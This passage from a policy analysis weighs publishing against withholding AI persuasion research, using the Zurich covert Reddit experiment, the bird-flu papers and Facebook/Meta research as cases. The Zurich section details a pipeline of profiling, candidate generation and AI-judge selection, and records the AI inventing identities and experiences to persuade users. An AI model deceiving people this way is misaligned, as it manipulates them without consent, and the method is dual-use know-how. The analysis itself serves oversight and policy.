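Public bodies can use persuasion findings to design safeguards, which is partly why AISI helped run the 2025 study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses manipulation among other risks. But a rule about manipulation isn't necessarily based on an experiment. The EU's Code of Practice listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk months before *Science* published the 2025 study.

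The clearest example of persuasion results being reused for defense involves the 2024 study in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) used the study's published transcripts to examine people who resisted. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive or too trusting of official sources. One was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". An average opinion score doesn't show these reactions, and some of these people may have become more attached to their beliefs.

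In the transcripts, the chatbot wrote 1.4 million words from a one-paragraph prompt. Without being told to, it often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method built on open questions, affirmation and summaries. Wardle and colleagues can't explain why it did this. They want researchers to publish every prompt, model version and processing rule, because a small change in wording may change how the chatbot argues.

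Wardle and colleagues are much warier about publishing transcripts than prompts. People tell these chatbots about their health and politics, and a detailed enough conversation can identify someone even without a name. The researchers in the 2024 study removed personal information before publishing, but that is not standard practice. Wardle and colleagues suggest different levels of access for different people. Their concern for participants leads them to much the same conclusion as the argument about misuse, which is to publish the short prompts and restrict the conversations.

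The researchers' work on resistance to persuasion is also dual-use. They hope it will help older people resist scammers and show how to make people less resistant to well-meant chatbots, but the same results would interest scammers.

### The Zurich experiment

The University of Zurich's covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView comes closest to a real test of withholding, because the researchers decided not to publish after they had results. People who post an opinion on this forum can award a "delta" to a reply that changes it, so the researchers could measure persuasion without a survey.

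The draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the method step by step. The system skipped posts that needed knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the rest to one of three approaches. A "generic" reply used only the post. A "personalised" reply also used personal details that another AI had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. A "community-aligned" reply came from a version of GPT-4o the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, used an AI judge to choose one through a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

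Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and community-aligned replies, which came from a model trained on successful comments, 9%. Human commenters earned one 3% of the time. The small gap between personalised and generic replies matches what Hackenburg and colleagues later found about personalisation, and the lower rate for community-aligned replies matches their result for imitation.

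The comparison with humans is less reliable. The team answered 1,061 posts but dropped 583 of them because someone later deleted the post, and those discussions may have gone differently. The human rate also includes people who wrote a quick comment in passing, so the researchers compared the AI with regular commenters. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than about 98% of the most experienced ones. But giving a delta is a public gesture that takes little effort, and it doesn't show whether the person still held the new view a week later.

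According to the abstract, no user suggested that the comments came from an AI. But Reddit had removed all but 13 of the roughly 34 accounts by the time the moderators went public. A propagandist who read only the abstract would overestimate how easily such accounts survive.

### How the study was withdrawn

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. In *META* (2025), a statement to users that April, the CMV (ChangeMyView) Mod Team said it would have refused permission if asked. The AI had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had also switched from the values-based arguments approved by the ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

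In a prompt they had published, the researchers falsely told the profiling AI that the users had "provided informed consent", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university told the site that its ethics committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

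The moderators asked the university to prevent publication. The university replied that it had no legal power to do so, that it had formally warned the lead researcher, and that suppressing the study would be out of proportion to the importance of its insights. Within days, Reddit's chief lawyer announced legal demands, and the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish.

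By then the draft was already public. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that public access to it had been cut off by 30 April, so the site linked to a copy it had downloaded. Reddit later authorised the moderators to release an archive of the AI's comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the archive in *How Far Did They Go?*, published in June 2026, and put their own labelled version online.

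The number of comments differs from one account to the next, mainly because the authors counted at different times.

| Count | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 478 posts | The draft abstract | Posts that nobody had deleted, which the results are based on |
| 1,061 posts | The draft abstract | All posts the team had answered when it wrote the draft, with the experiment still running |
| 1,532 comments | The released archive | Comments by 33 accounts in 1,515 discussions |
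| 1,783 comments | Press reports | The total the accounts posted |

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the highest figure, which agrees with the "more than 1,700" in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Reddit or the moderators may have already deleted the 251 comments missing from the archive, though that is a guess. Comments posted after the draft probably account for some of the difference between the draft and the archive. The archive also lists five forums rather than one.

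### What the withdrawal kept secret

Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI to label the tactics in each comment. About 75% of the comments cited an outside source such as a law or a study, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which the AI that wrote them did not have. In 43%, that AI claimed an identity for itself. Earlier research found that people who argue on the forum make such claims to authority in fewer than half of their comments. That research covered other discussions, so part of the difference may come from the topics. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that making AI accounts identify themselves will not be enough, and that auditors should also examine how such systems build credibility.

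They could not find out which tactics worked best for which approach, because the archive doesn't show which model wrote each comment or whether it was personalised. For the same reason, outsiders can't properly check the 18% success rate.

For anyone worried about misuse, the withdrawal therefore withheld the wrong material. An imitator can read the whole procedure in the abstract, copy the profiling prompt from a news site and study 1,532 examples, but a sceptic lacks the labels needed to test the headline result. This is not a fair test of careful secrecy, because the researchers had not set out to hide a dangerous technique. Still, it suggests that withdrawing a draft after it has circulated is more likely to stop people from checking the results than from copying the method.

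It is unclear whether anyone has copied the method. Public reports of the case mention journalists and academics using the material, but no propagandists. Reddit promised to keep improving its detection of fake accounts, but it was responding to the deception and would presumably have made the same promise without seeing the success rates.

### Objecting to the method and objecting to the findings

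The moderators wanted the study suppressed because of how the researchers had gathered the data. They objected to the deception, the profiling and the invented identities, and wrote that the research "demonstrates nothing new". If so, propagandists could learn nothing from it. The moderators also told users they had a right to know and released the comments, which suggests they did not fear the contents.

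Their argument for suppression was about deterrence. Publishing the results, they said, would encourage other researchers to experiment on communities without asking, and losing a publication was a reasonable consequence. They added that there were better ways to study the subject. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on the users. (A test like that can't show whether the forum's own members would change their minds, which was the gap the Zurich team wanted to fill.)

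The university weighed the harm to participants against the value of the findings and judged the harm minimal. Critics disagreed that the harm was minimal. In a post quoted by Retraction Watch, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Misuse by propagandists was barely discussed in the dispute, though the researchers had raised it in their abstract as a reason for platforms to build better detection.

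The withdrawal worked reasonably well as a penalty even though the draft leaked, because the researchers stayed anonymous and didn't get a published paper, which is what academics usually want from a study. Many companies wouldn't mind that penalty. A company that secretly tested persuasion on its customers might prefer to keep the results private and use them in its next product, and the customers would never learn about the test. To deter that, regulators would need a different penalty, such as a fine, and a rule that the company must tell the people it experimented on.

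## What restrictions on dangerous virus research achieved

The Zurich researchers' draft had already circulated when they decided not to publish it. Biologists had a similar problem in 2011, when two papers on bird flu reached journals before anyone had decided who should be able to read them in full. The US government first tried to control what such papers revealed, and later began controlling which experiments it would pay for.

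### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. By February 2013, the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. In 2011 two teams, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, each reported a laboratory version of the virus that could spread through the air between mammals. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new properties. The results suggested that the wild virus might one day cause a pandemic, which health officials needed to know, but the papers might also help someone start one.

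A US government institute had funded both teams. Kawaoka sent his paper to the British journal *Nature*, and Fouchier sent his to the American journal *Science*. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September, though he reportedly declined to give the exact details, according to a chronology for the Biological Weapons Convention (2012).

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the US government, then reviewed both papers. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes five and a half weeks of deliberation, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that someone could misuse. Approved scientists and health officials would receive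 those details separately.

The board could only advise. Federal policy was to classify research that had to stay secret and leave everything else open, and nobody had classified these studies. WKYU (2012), a public radio station in Kentucky, reported that the journals and researchers voluntarily held off publishing.

### Why sharing with vetted scientists failed

*Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to cut details from the papers on the condition that the US government created a way to get those details to people who needed them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, but no such system existed.

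The WHO held a meeting on the papers in February 2012. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reports that participants considered sharing the details only with approved recipients. They concluded that national and international laws made such a system too difficult to set up and regulate quickly, so they rejected redaction for these two papers. They favoured full publication, but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety and security.

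The board's plan also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011 WHO members had agreed on a framework for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of studying them. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) lists a WHO statement from that December expressing concern that the new research could undermine the framework. Under the board's plan, countries that supplied virus samples might have needed American approval to read what scientists had learned about the virus. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service that the WHO's wish to protect this fragile agreement and the large number of scientists taking part probably inclined the meeting against restrictions (CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*).

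Even with the law settled, someone would have had to draw up the list of approved readers. Including all the laboratories that monitor outbreaks would have made the list so long that the findings would probably have leaked.

### The board reverses its advice

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. The authors had revised their papers, and members heard unpublished information about the virus in the wild and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. Members voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once further scientific clarifications had been made to it.

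The majority thought nobody could misuse Fouchier's data in the near future, while the minority thought the paper could help an attacker immediately. The majority also expected the paper to improve the monitoring of flu in animals and people. The minority replied that monitoring was too slow to catch a dangerous virus before it spread, and that the findings might distract from more important changes in wild viruses. Even with classified information, the experts could not agree on how much the paper would help attackers or defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe later asked the same questions about AI research.

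According to The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized*, Michael Osterholm, a flu specialist on the board who had voted to publish only one of the papers, criticised the process in a letter to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. The government accepted the board's new advice anyway. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science*, which normally charges readers, published Fouchier's in June and made it free to read.

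The dispute delayed the papers by about half a year and led to some rewriting, but the planned redaction never happened. Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any misuse. The dispute also made two technical papers famous, which is consistent with Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard.

The Dutch government treated sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology and required a licence. Fouchier applied under protest and received one in April 2012. Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court, arguing that European export rules exempt basic scientific research. A court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question. A licence requirement is binding, unlike the American board's advice, but it only works if officials hear about a paper before it leaves the country.

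### A toxin sequence withheld until there was a treatment

Partial release did go ahead in October 2013, when scientists at the California Department of Public Health published two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* on what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, which no available antitoxin could neutralise. GBH's *Who's protecting whom from deadly toxin* (2014) recounts that they asked the journal to leave out the genetic sequence and the editors agreed. The journal normally required authors to release sequences. Its deputy editor, David Hooper, said the data "wouldn't be withheld forever" (CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*). The scientists and editors planned to publish the sequence once there was an effective treatment.

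Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* (2013) that they knew of no earlier case in which a life science journal had removed material from a paper for security reasons. Their group included Osterholm and Paul Keim, who had chaired the biosecurity board during the bird flu dispute. They praised the decision to remove the material but thought it left questions about how to handle future cases.

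Several things made this case easier than bird flu. The researchers wanted the restriction, so nobody had to impose it. The sequence was a single item, and the rest of the paper was still useful without it. The main users of the sequence would be the fairly small number of groups able to develop an antitoxin, not health officials in dozens of countries. And everyone knew what had to happen before the researchers would release it.

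The danger, however, turned out to be overstated. Johnson (2014), who had studied these toxins for 30 years, called the new type "purported" in a letter to the journal. In 2015 researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the University of Wisconsin reported that it was less of a threat than the first papers had suggested (CIDRAP). An existing antitoxin worked against it.

So the reason for secrecy was partly a mistake, and secrecy probably made it harder to find. An AI company that withholds a technique because it seems unusually persuasive could make the same error. The effect might come from unusual subjects or a weak control group, and outsiders who couldn't repeat the experiment would have to take the company's word that the technique was dangerous.

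### From the finished paper to the experiment

When the board reversed its advice in 2012, it also argued that officials should identify risky work early in the research, not when a paper is ready to publish. By then the researchers have spent years on the project, the results may have leaked, and any restriction looks like censorship. US policy has since moved unevenly towards earlier control.

In 2014 the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began requiring an extra review before funding experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

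The new review panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the research. It also says the NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan during the pause, and that the panel never reviewed that work afterward. The NIH has disputed that the Wuhan experiments met its definition of gain-of-function research. The reach of a review therefore depends heavily on who decides which projects need it.

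In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the existing rules into one policy, due to take effect a year later, with guidance on communicating findings responsibly. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff viewed the policy, write that the government rescinded it soon after introducing it. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement and directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In June the NIH ended its support for such work in certain foreign countries and suspended it elsewhere, according to a summary by the University of Maine.

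The replacement came in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent board must review any project that might have such a result before it receives funding. Researchers who break the rules, and their institutions, can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

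The policy is much less strict about finished papers. It suggests that journals consider reviewing risky manuscripts more strictly but does not require them to. The health department's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), states that the policy is not meant to impede publication. Still, the policy lists information hazards among the serious consequences that reviewers must consider, so reviewers could object to an experiment because of what an attacker could learn from its results.

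The rules were still being developed in late 2026. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review panels. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, the research the agency had flagged as potentially dangerous remains paused until its own requirements are in place.

Reviewing an experiment early also has a drawback, because reviewers must judge results that don't exist yet. If they reject the experiment, nobody learns anything from it, whereas a redacted paper still gives its conclusions. The broad wording of the 2026 policy makes the reviewers' task harder. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, fears that the policy could prove both too loose and too strict. About half of the 40 projects stopped in 2025 involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable,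 according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

### How well the comparison fits persuasion

The worst case is far less severe for most persuasion findings than for dangerous virus research. A new pandemic could kill millions of people within months. In the comparison of AI with expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect on opinion had worn off within ten months. The biosecurity board supported withholding information only if someone could directly misuse it to pose a significant, near-term risk to public health and safety, or if no possible benefit could justify the danger. Few persuasion findings would come close to meeting that standard. However, a chatbot that decided a national election could do lasting damage, and its influence, unlike a pandemic, might go unnoticed.

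Viruses can also escape from a laboratory by accident and cause harm whether or not the researchers planned to publish, which is a major reason for reviewing virus experiments in advance. A persuasive chatbot in a controlled study can't spread that way. The case for reviewing persuasion experiments in advance is that they can deceive participants, as the Zurich study did, and can produce models and scored conversations that someone might later steal or misuse.

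An attacker needs less to copy a persuasion technique than to repeat a virus experiment. The Congressional Research Service noted that even with the published methods, repeating the bird flu work would take further knowledge and skill, and laws limit access to the most dangerous pathogens. Publishing a virus paper therefore removes one of several barriers. To use a persuasion prompt, an attacker needs only a chatbot. A reward model and the conversations needed to train it are more like controlled laboratory materials.

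Countermeasures are harder to define for persuasion. Publication of the toxin's details could wait for an antitoxin, which a laboratory can test, but no single test would show that the public is safe from a persuasion technique. Even showing people a chatbot's instructions only halved its effect. A company could still choose a narrower condition, such as releasing the details once it has changed its own chatbot and warned other companies. It should also set a date, or it could put off that work and keep the finding secret indefinitely.

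Virus research has had independent review at some stages, and persuasion research has much less of it. The biosecurity board was separate from the two research teams, and the 2026 policy requires the government to name the members of its new review board and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. In Europe, the AI Office receives companies' reports on harmful manipulation, but it does not routinely decide in advance which experiments a company may run or what it should publish.

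Public funding gives governments far more power over virologists than over AI companies. Both bird flu teams had American grants, so the government could have set conditions before they started, whereas AI companies pay for their own experiments. The 2026 virus policy does not control all privately funded research either, because that would require further legislation. But institutions that take federal life science money must report any potentially dangerous gain-of-function work they do with other funds. A government could ask for similar reports from AI companies that want public contracts. Otherwise it would need a law that applies to them directly.

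Laboratories monitoring bird flu in many countries might have needed the details that the board wanted to hide. Fewer people need the methods and materials behind a persuasion finding, so vetted access is more practical than it was for bird flu research, provided an American company does not decide alone whether a researcher in Indonesia or Brazil qualifies.

### What AI companies can borrow

Reviewing experiments before they start is worth copying for the riskiest work, such as training a model to be as persuasive as possible. The company could show an independent panel its plan for protecting participants, storing the model and data, and publishing the results. It would then have made its promises before anyone knew whether the results were embarrassing. Ordinary tests of a new model should not need the panel's permission, because delays would give companies another excuse not to test.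 Even for riskier work, a panel should usually set conditions rather than refuse, since a ban could conflict with the EU Code's testing rules.

A system for sharing restricted findings also needs to exist before a company has findings to restrict. In 2012, even the board members who disagreed about Fouchier's paper agreed that the world urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive science, but they were trying to solve the problem while two journals waited. The rules for a persuasion archive could be set in advance, including who may request access, who decides, how quickly they must answer and which country's law applies. An independent team should also get early access to any finding that a company calls dangerous, so that it can catch a mistake like the one about botulinum toxin sooner.

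The American funding ban is a poor template for rules on persuasion research. Chatbots that help people stop smoking or accept a vaccine also change beliefs, and a rule as broad as the 2026 virus policy could delay studies of these chatbots, just as the suspensions stopped research on tuberculosis. A persuasion rule should require review only for the things it names, such as models trained specifically to persuade and large sets of scored conversations.

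## What behavioural advertising shows about leaving the choice to companies

Governments could put conditions on virus research because they paid for much of it. They couldn't do the same for research on behavioural advertising, which uses data on what people do online to decide who sees which advertisement. Companies such as Facebook paid for their own studies and chose which ones to publish, while academics published similar work openly. A political consultancy used the kind of method that academics had published, which looks like a reason for secrecy. But much of what Facebook learned about its users came out only through leaks and lawsuits, so there also seems to be a case for disclosure.

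### Predicting personality from Facebook likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) tested how much a stranger could infer about people from the pages and products they "liked" on Facebook. These likes were public by default at the time. The data came from 58,466 American volunteers who had used myPersonality, a Facebook app offering psychological tests, and had liked an average of 170 things each. The researchers reduced 55,814 different likes to 100 underlying patterns, which they used to predict each person's traits.

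Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. For a gay man and a straight man, the figure was 88%. Picking out individuals from the whole sample is much harder. Only 4.3% of the men counted as gay, so a list of those the model rated most likely to be gay could still include many straight men.

Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness (a liking for new ideas and experiences) and 0.40 for extraversion. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the differences between people. Kosinski and colleagues point out that this correlation is close to the 0.50 found when people take the same questionnaire twice, but a figure as low as 0.50 also means the questionnaire was imprecise.

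The paper suggested that insurance advertisements could stress security to anxious people. It also warned that companies, governments or even friends could infer things that people had chosen not to share, which could endanger their freedom or lives. The researchers released their data as well as their results, through the myPersonality project's database.

### Advertisements matched to personality

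Four years later, two of the same researchers helped test whether such predictions could sell things. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three advertising campaigns that reached 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select introverts, but they could select people interested in the science fiction series *Stargate*, who were more introverted than average in the myPersonality data.

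The first campaign promoted a beauty retailer to British women aged 18 to 40. Some advertisements were designed for extraverts and others for introverts, and each kind went to both groups. The second campaign promoted a crossword app in the same way, with advertisements designed for people high or low in openness. The table shows purchases per 100,000 women for the retailer and installations per 1,000 people for the app, calculated from the researchers' counts.

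| Product and audience | Matching advertisement | Mismatched advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Women who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, which is the basis for the paper's claim of "up to 50% more purchases". In absolute terms, matching produced about five extra purchases per 100,000 women. It did not increase clicks.

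A mismatched advertisement is also a weak baseline, because no sensible advertiser would choose one. Without personality data, the retailer would have looked for the advertisement that worked best overall. Showing every woman the introverted version would have produced roughly 13.6 purchases per 100,000, compared with 15.1 for matching, and a gap that small could be due to chance. For the crossword app, the low-openness advertisement did at least as well as the alternative with both audiences, so matching was no better than showing it to everyone.

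The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to an audience whose likes suggested introversion. An advertisement about winding down after a hard day brought about 15% more installations than the company's usual one, which promised "intense action". The campaign had only one audience, so the new wording might have worked better with any audience, although further analysis by Matz and colleagues suggests that this was not the whole explanation.

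Eckles, Gordon and Johnson challenged the experiments themselves in a 2018 letter to the journal, objecting that people had not been randomly assigned to advertisements. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software then selects who within it is shown each advertisement, favouring people who are likely to respond. The matching advertisements could therefore have sold more because keener shoppers saw them, even if the wording made no difference. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) describes the same flaw in the comparison tools that advertising platforms offer generally. Matz and colleagues replied that the software was very unlikely to explain their results. Facebook was best placed to settle the dispute because it controlled who saw each advertisement.

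### What Cambridge Analytica took from the research

Cambridge Analytica was the brand name of a group of companies called SCL. In June 2014 SCL agreed to buy data on American voters from a company set up by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 people used Kogan's personality quiz app, which collected their likes and those of their Facebook friends, who had not agreed to take part. Facebook later estimated that the app had gathered data on up to 87 million people.

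The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated for three years. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) traced the method to Kogan's own earlier work on likes and personality. This makes it hard to establish whether the consultancy drew on the work of Kosinski and colleagues, although they had published the same basic idea a year before the contract. The consultancy could not have learned anything from the 2017 advertising paper, which came out after the 2016 American election.

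The idea was also easier to come by than the data. The ICO found that the consultancy mostly used free, widely available software, but the data was scarce. Kogan could collect it because Facebook let apps see information about their users' friends. Facebook restricted that access in April 2014 and refused Kogan's request for an extension the next month, but it let his app keep running through a grace period that lasted into 2015. Ending the grace period early would have cut off the data, whereas withholding the 2013 paper might have delayed somebody's having the idea.

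There is very little evidence that any of this changed votes. SCL claimed to hold more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The ICO also thought the personality predictions were much less accurate for people outside the original sample, and found that SCL's own staff doubted the company's public claims. It suspected that campaigns had used some of the data, perhaps including in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine which campaign had used what. It found no involvement by SCL in Britain's EU referendum beyond some early enquiries.

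Critics thought the press made too much of that last finding. Byline Times (2020) complained that commentators had treated a letter of limited scope as proof that nobody had done wrong. *Behind Cambridge Analytica lay a bigger threat to our democracy* (Cobbe, 2020) accepted that there was no smoking gun but argued that the consultancy had distracted people from Facebook's own power.

The regulator was investigating how companies handled data and did not test whether the advertisements persuaded anyone. The consultancy published no such test either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added less than one point, which suggests that any effect was small, though they studied conversations rather than advertisements. The Cambridge Analytica case shows that people's data was abused, but it provides little evidence that persuasion research changed an election. Facebook paid a £500,000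 fine in Britain over the abuse. Its parent company, Meta, later agreed to pay $725 million to settle a lawsuit brought by users (Fortune, 2023).

### Publishing as a warning

Kosinski has defended the research as a warning. "I've been warning about these risks for years," he told Stanford Graduate School of Business. The school also says he never worked for Cambridge Analytica. Matz and her colleagues on the advertising study called for a public debate about when to allow such targeting, according to Columbia Business School's *Just one click can reveal your most basic motivations*. Their paper gave the example of a casino targeting people whose personalities made them prone to problem gambling.

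The 2013 paper did contain a clear warning, so the warning was not an excuse invented after the scandal. It is less clear that it did much good. The audits and fines that the ICO lists came years later, after press reports about Cambridge Analytica. Matz and colleagues also noted that letting people opt out of tracking would not have stopped their own campaigns, which collected no information about individuals.

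Warning people that they are being targeted does not seem to be enough either. In a pilot study for *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 565 people saw political advertisements, some chosen to suit their personality. A pop-up warning about the targeting did not detectably make the matched advertisements less persuasive. A warning published in a journal helps mainly if a platform or regulator acts on it.

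Publication also had the benefit of giving readers reason to doubt what Cambridge Analytica told its clients, because the figures showed that the predictions of personality were rough and the effects on sales were small.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 of its users saw. Its software showed one group fewer posts containing positive words and another group fewer posts containing negative words. It hid posts at random from control groups. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

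Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, a team from Facebook and Cornell University, published the results in 2014. When people saw fewer positive posts, they used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The largest effect in the study was 0.02 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.034 Kalla found for a stealthy chatbot. Word counts also measure what people write, which may differ from what they feel.

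The effect was small, but many users were angry that Facebook had tried to alter their moods without asking, relying on terms of service that few people read. The journal printed an expression of concern about consent. That October, Facebook's technology chief admitted that the company had been unprepared for the criticism and announced stricter internal review of sensitive research. As in the Zurich case, people objected to the experiment more than to the finding. But users learned of the experiment only because Facebook published it, so the company would have avoided the scandal by keeping the results private.

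Facebook kept publishing research. In 2017 its researchers acknowledged in a company post that passively reading other people's updates could leave users feeling worse. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used large experiments at Facebook to study how well advertisers measure the effects of their ads, and two of the researchers worked for the company. In 2023, Meta staff and outside academics published several experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. The project's independent observer described the arrangement as "independence by permission", because the academics depended on Meta for access.

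It is impossible to say whether Facebook published less because of the backlash. It later came to light that the company was publishing selectively, releasing some research on its users and keeping other findings internal. Outsiders could not tell how the published findings differed from the unpublished ones.

### Research that leaked

In May 2017, *The Australian* newspaper obtained a document that Facebook staff had prepared for a large bank. The document described how Facebook could tell from their activity when young people, including users as young as 14, felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said the analysis used anonymous, combined data and was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves.

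Facebook also admitted that the work had not gone through the research review process it had strengthened after the emotion experiment. That process evidently missed research done for a customer. Whatever the document's purpose, it gave a bank information about teenagers that their parents did not have.

A much larger leak followed in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and the authorities. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure applied to girls who already had such problems. It added that teenage girls who struggled with any of 11 of the 12 difficulties in the survey were more likely to say Instagram helped than to say it made things worse.

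The reply was partly fair. A survey that asks people what makes them feel bad can't establish the cause, and a single slide can leave out a lot of context. But outsiders could compare the slide with the rest of the survey only after the leak, when Facebook published two of the slide presentations with its own comments. If it had published them earlier, it could have supplied the context before the leak.

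The leak may also have made Meta more secretive. In September 2025, current and former employees told the US Congress that after the leak the company had tightened its rules on sensitive research and encouraged researchers to involve lawyers, which could keep findings confidential. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

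### The stopped study and the lawsuits

The most serious allegation concerns Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research* (2025), a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, internal documents recorded that people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Lawyers for American school districts allege that Meta then ended the work, dismissed the findings as tainted by hostile media coverage, and told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee compared staying quiet about the findings to the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

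Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and accused the lawyers of cherry-picking quotations. The first claim is plausible, since people who give up Facebook know they have, and may report feeling better because they expect to. But a company can publish a flawed study and explain the flaws, or run a better one. Economists also published a similar result in 2020, from an experiment in which leaving Facebook for four weeks slightly improved people's well-being. The secrecy therefore had less effect on what scientists could learn than on what Meta could tell Congress and parents.

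In 2026, courts began to impose penalties in cases about harm to young users. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. In June, a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

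Later that month, Meta settled with a coalition of American states during a trial in Oakland, California. It agreed to limit teenagers' use of its platforms and to pay about $12 billion, or up to $17.1 billion if its competitors accept similar obligations. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, note that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement therefore does not establish why Project Mercury ended. Claims by individuals and school districts continue.

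The trials made thousands of internal documents public, according to an expert interviewed in OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). The public will learn less from the settlement. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents and can report concerns to the states, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. CyberInsider reports that Meta will also give a new research foundation data from users who consent. Those users may differ from users who don't, perhaps most of all from struggling teenagers who don't want anyone looking.

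### What a company would learn from this

To a company in 2020, keeping findings private looked safer than publishing them. Facebook had met immediate outrage in 2014 when it published a study that found a tiny effect, while Project Mercury stayed out of the news for five years. The lawsuits that eventually followed did far more damage than the outrage had, but in 2020 they were distant and uncertain, and the managers who make such decisions may have changed jobs by the time a case reaches court.

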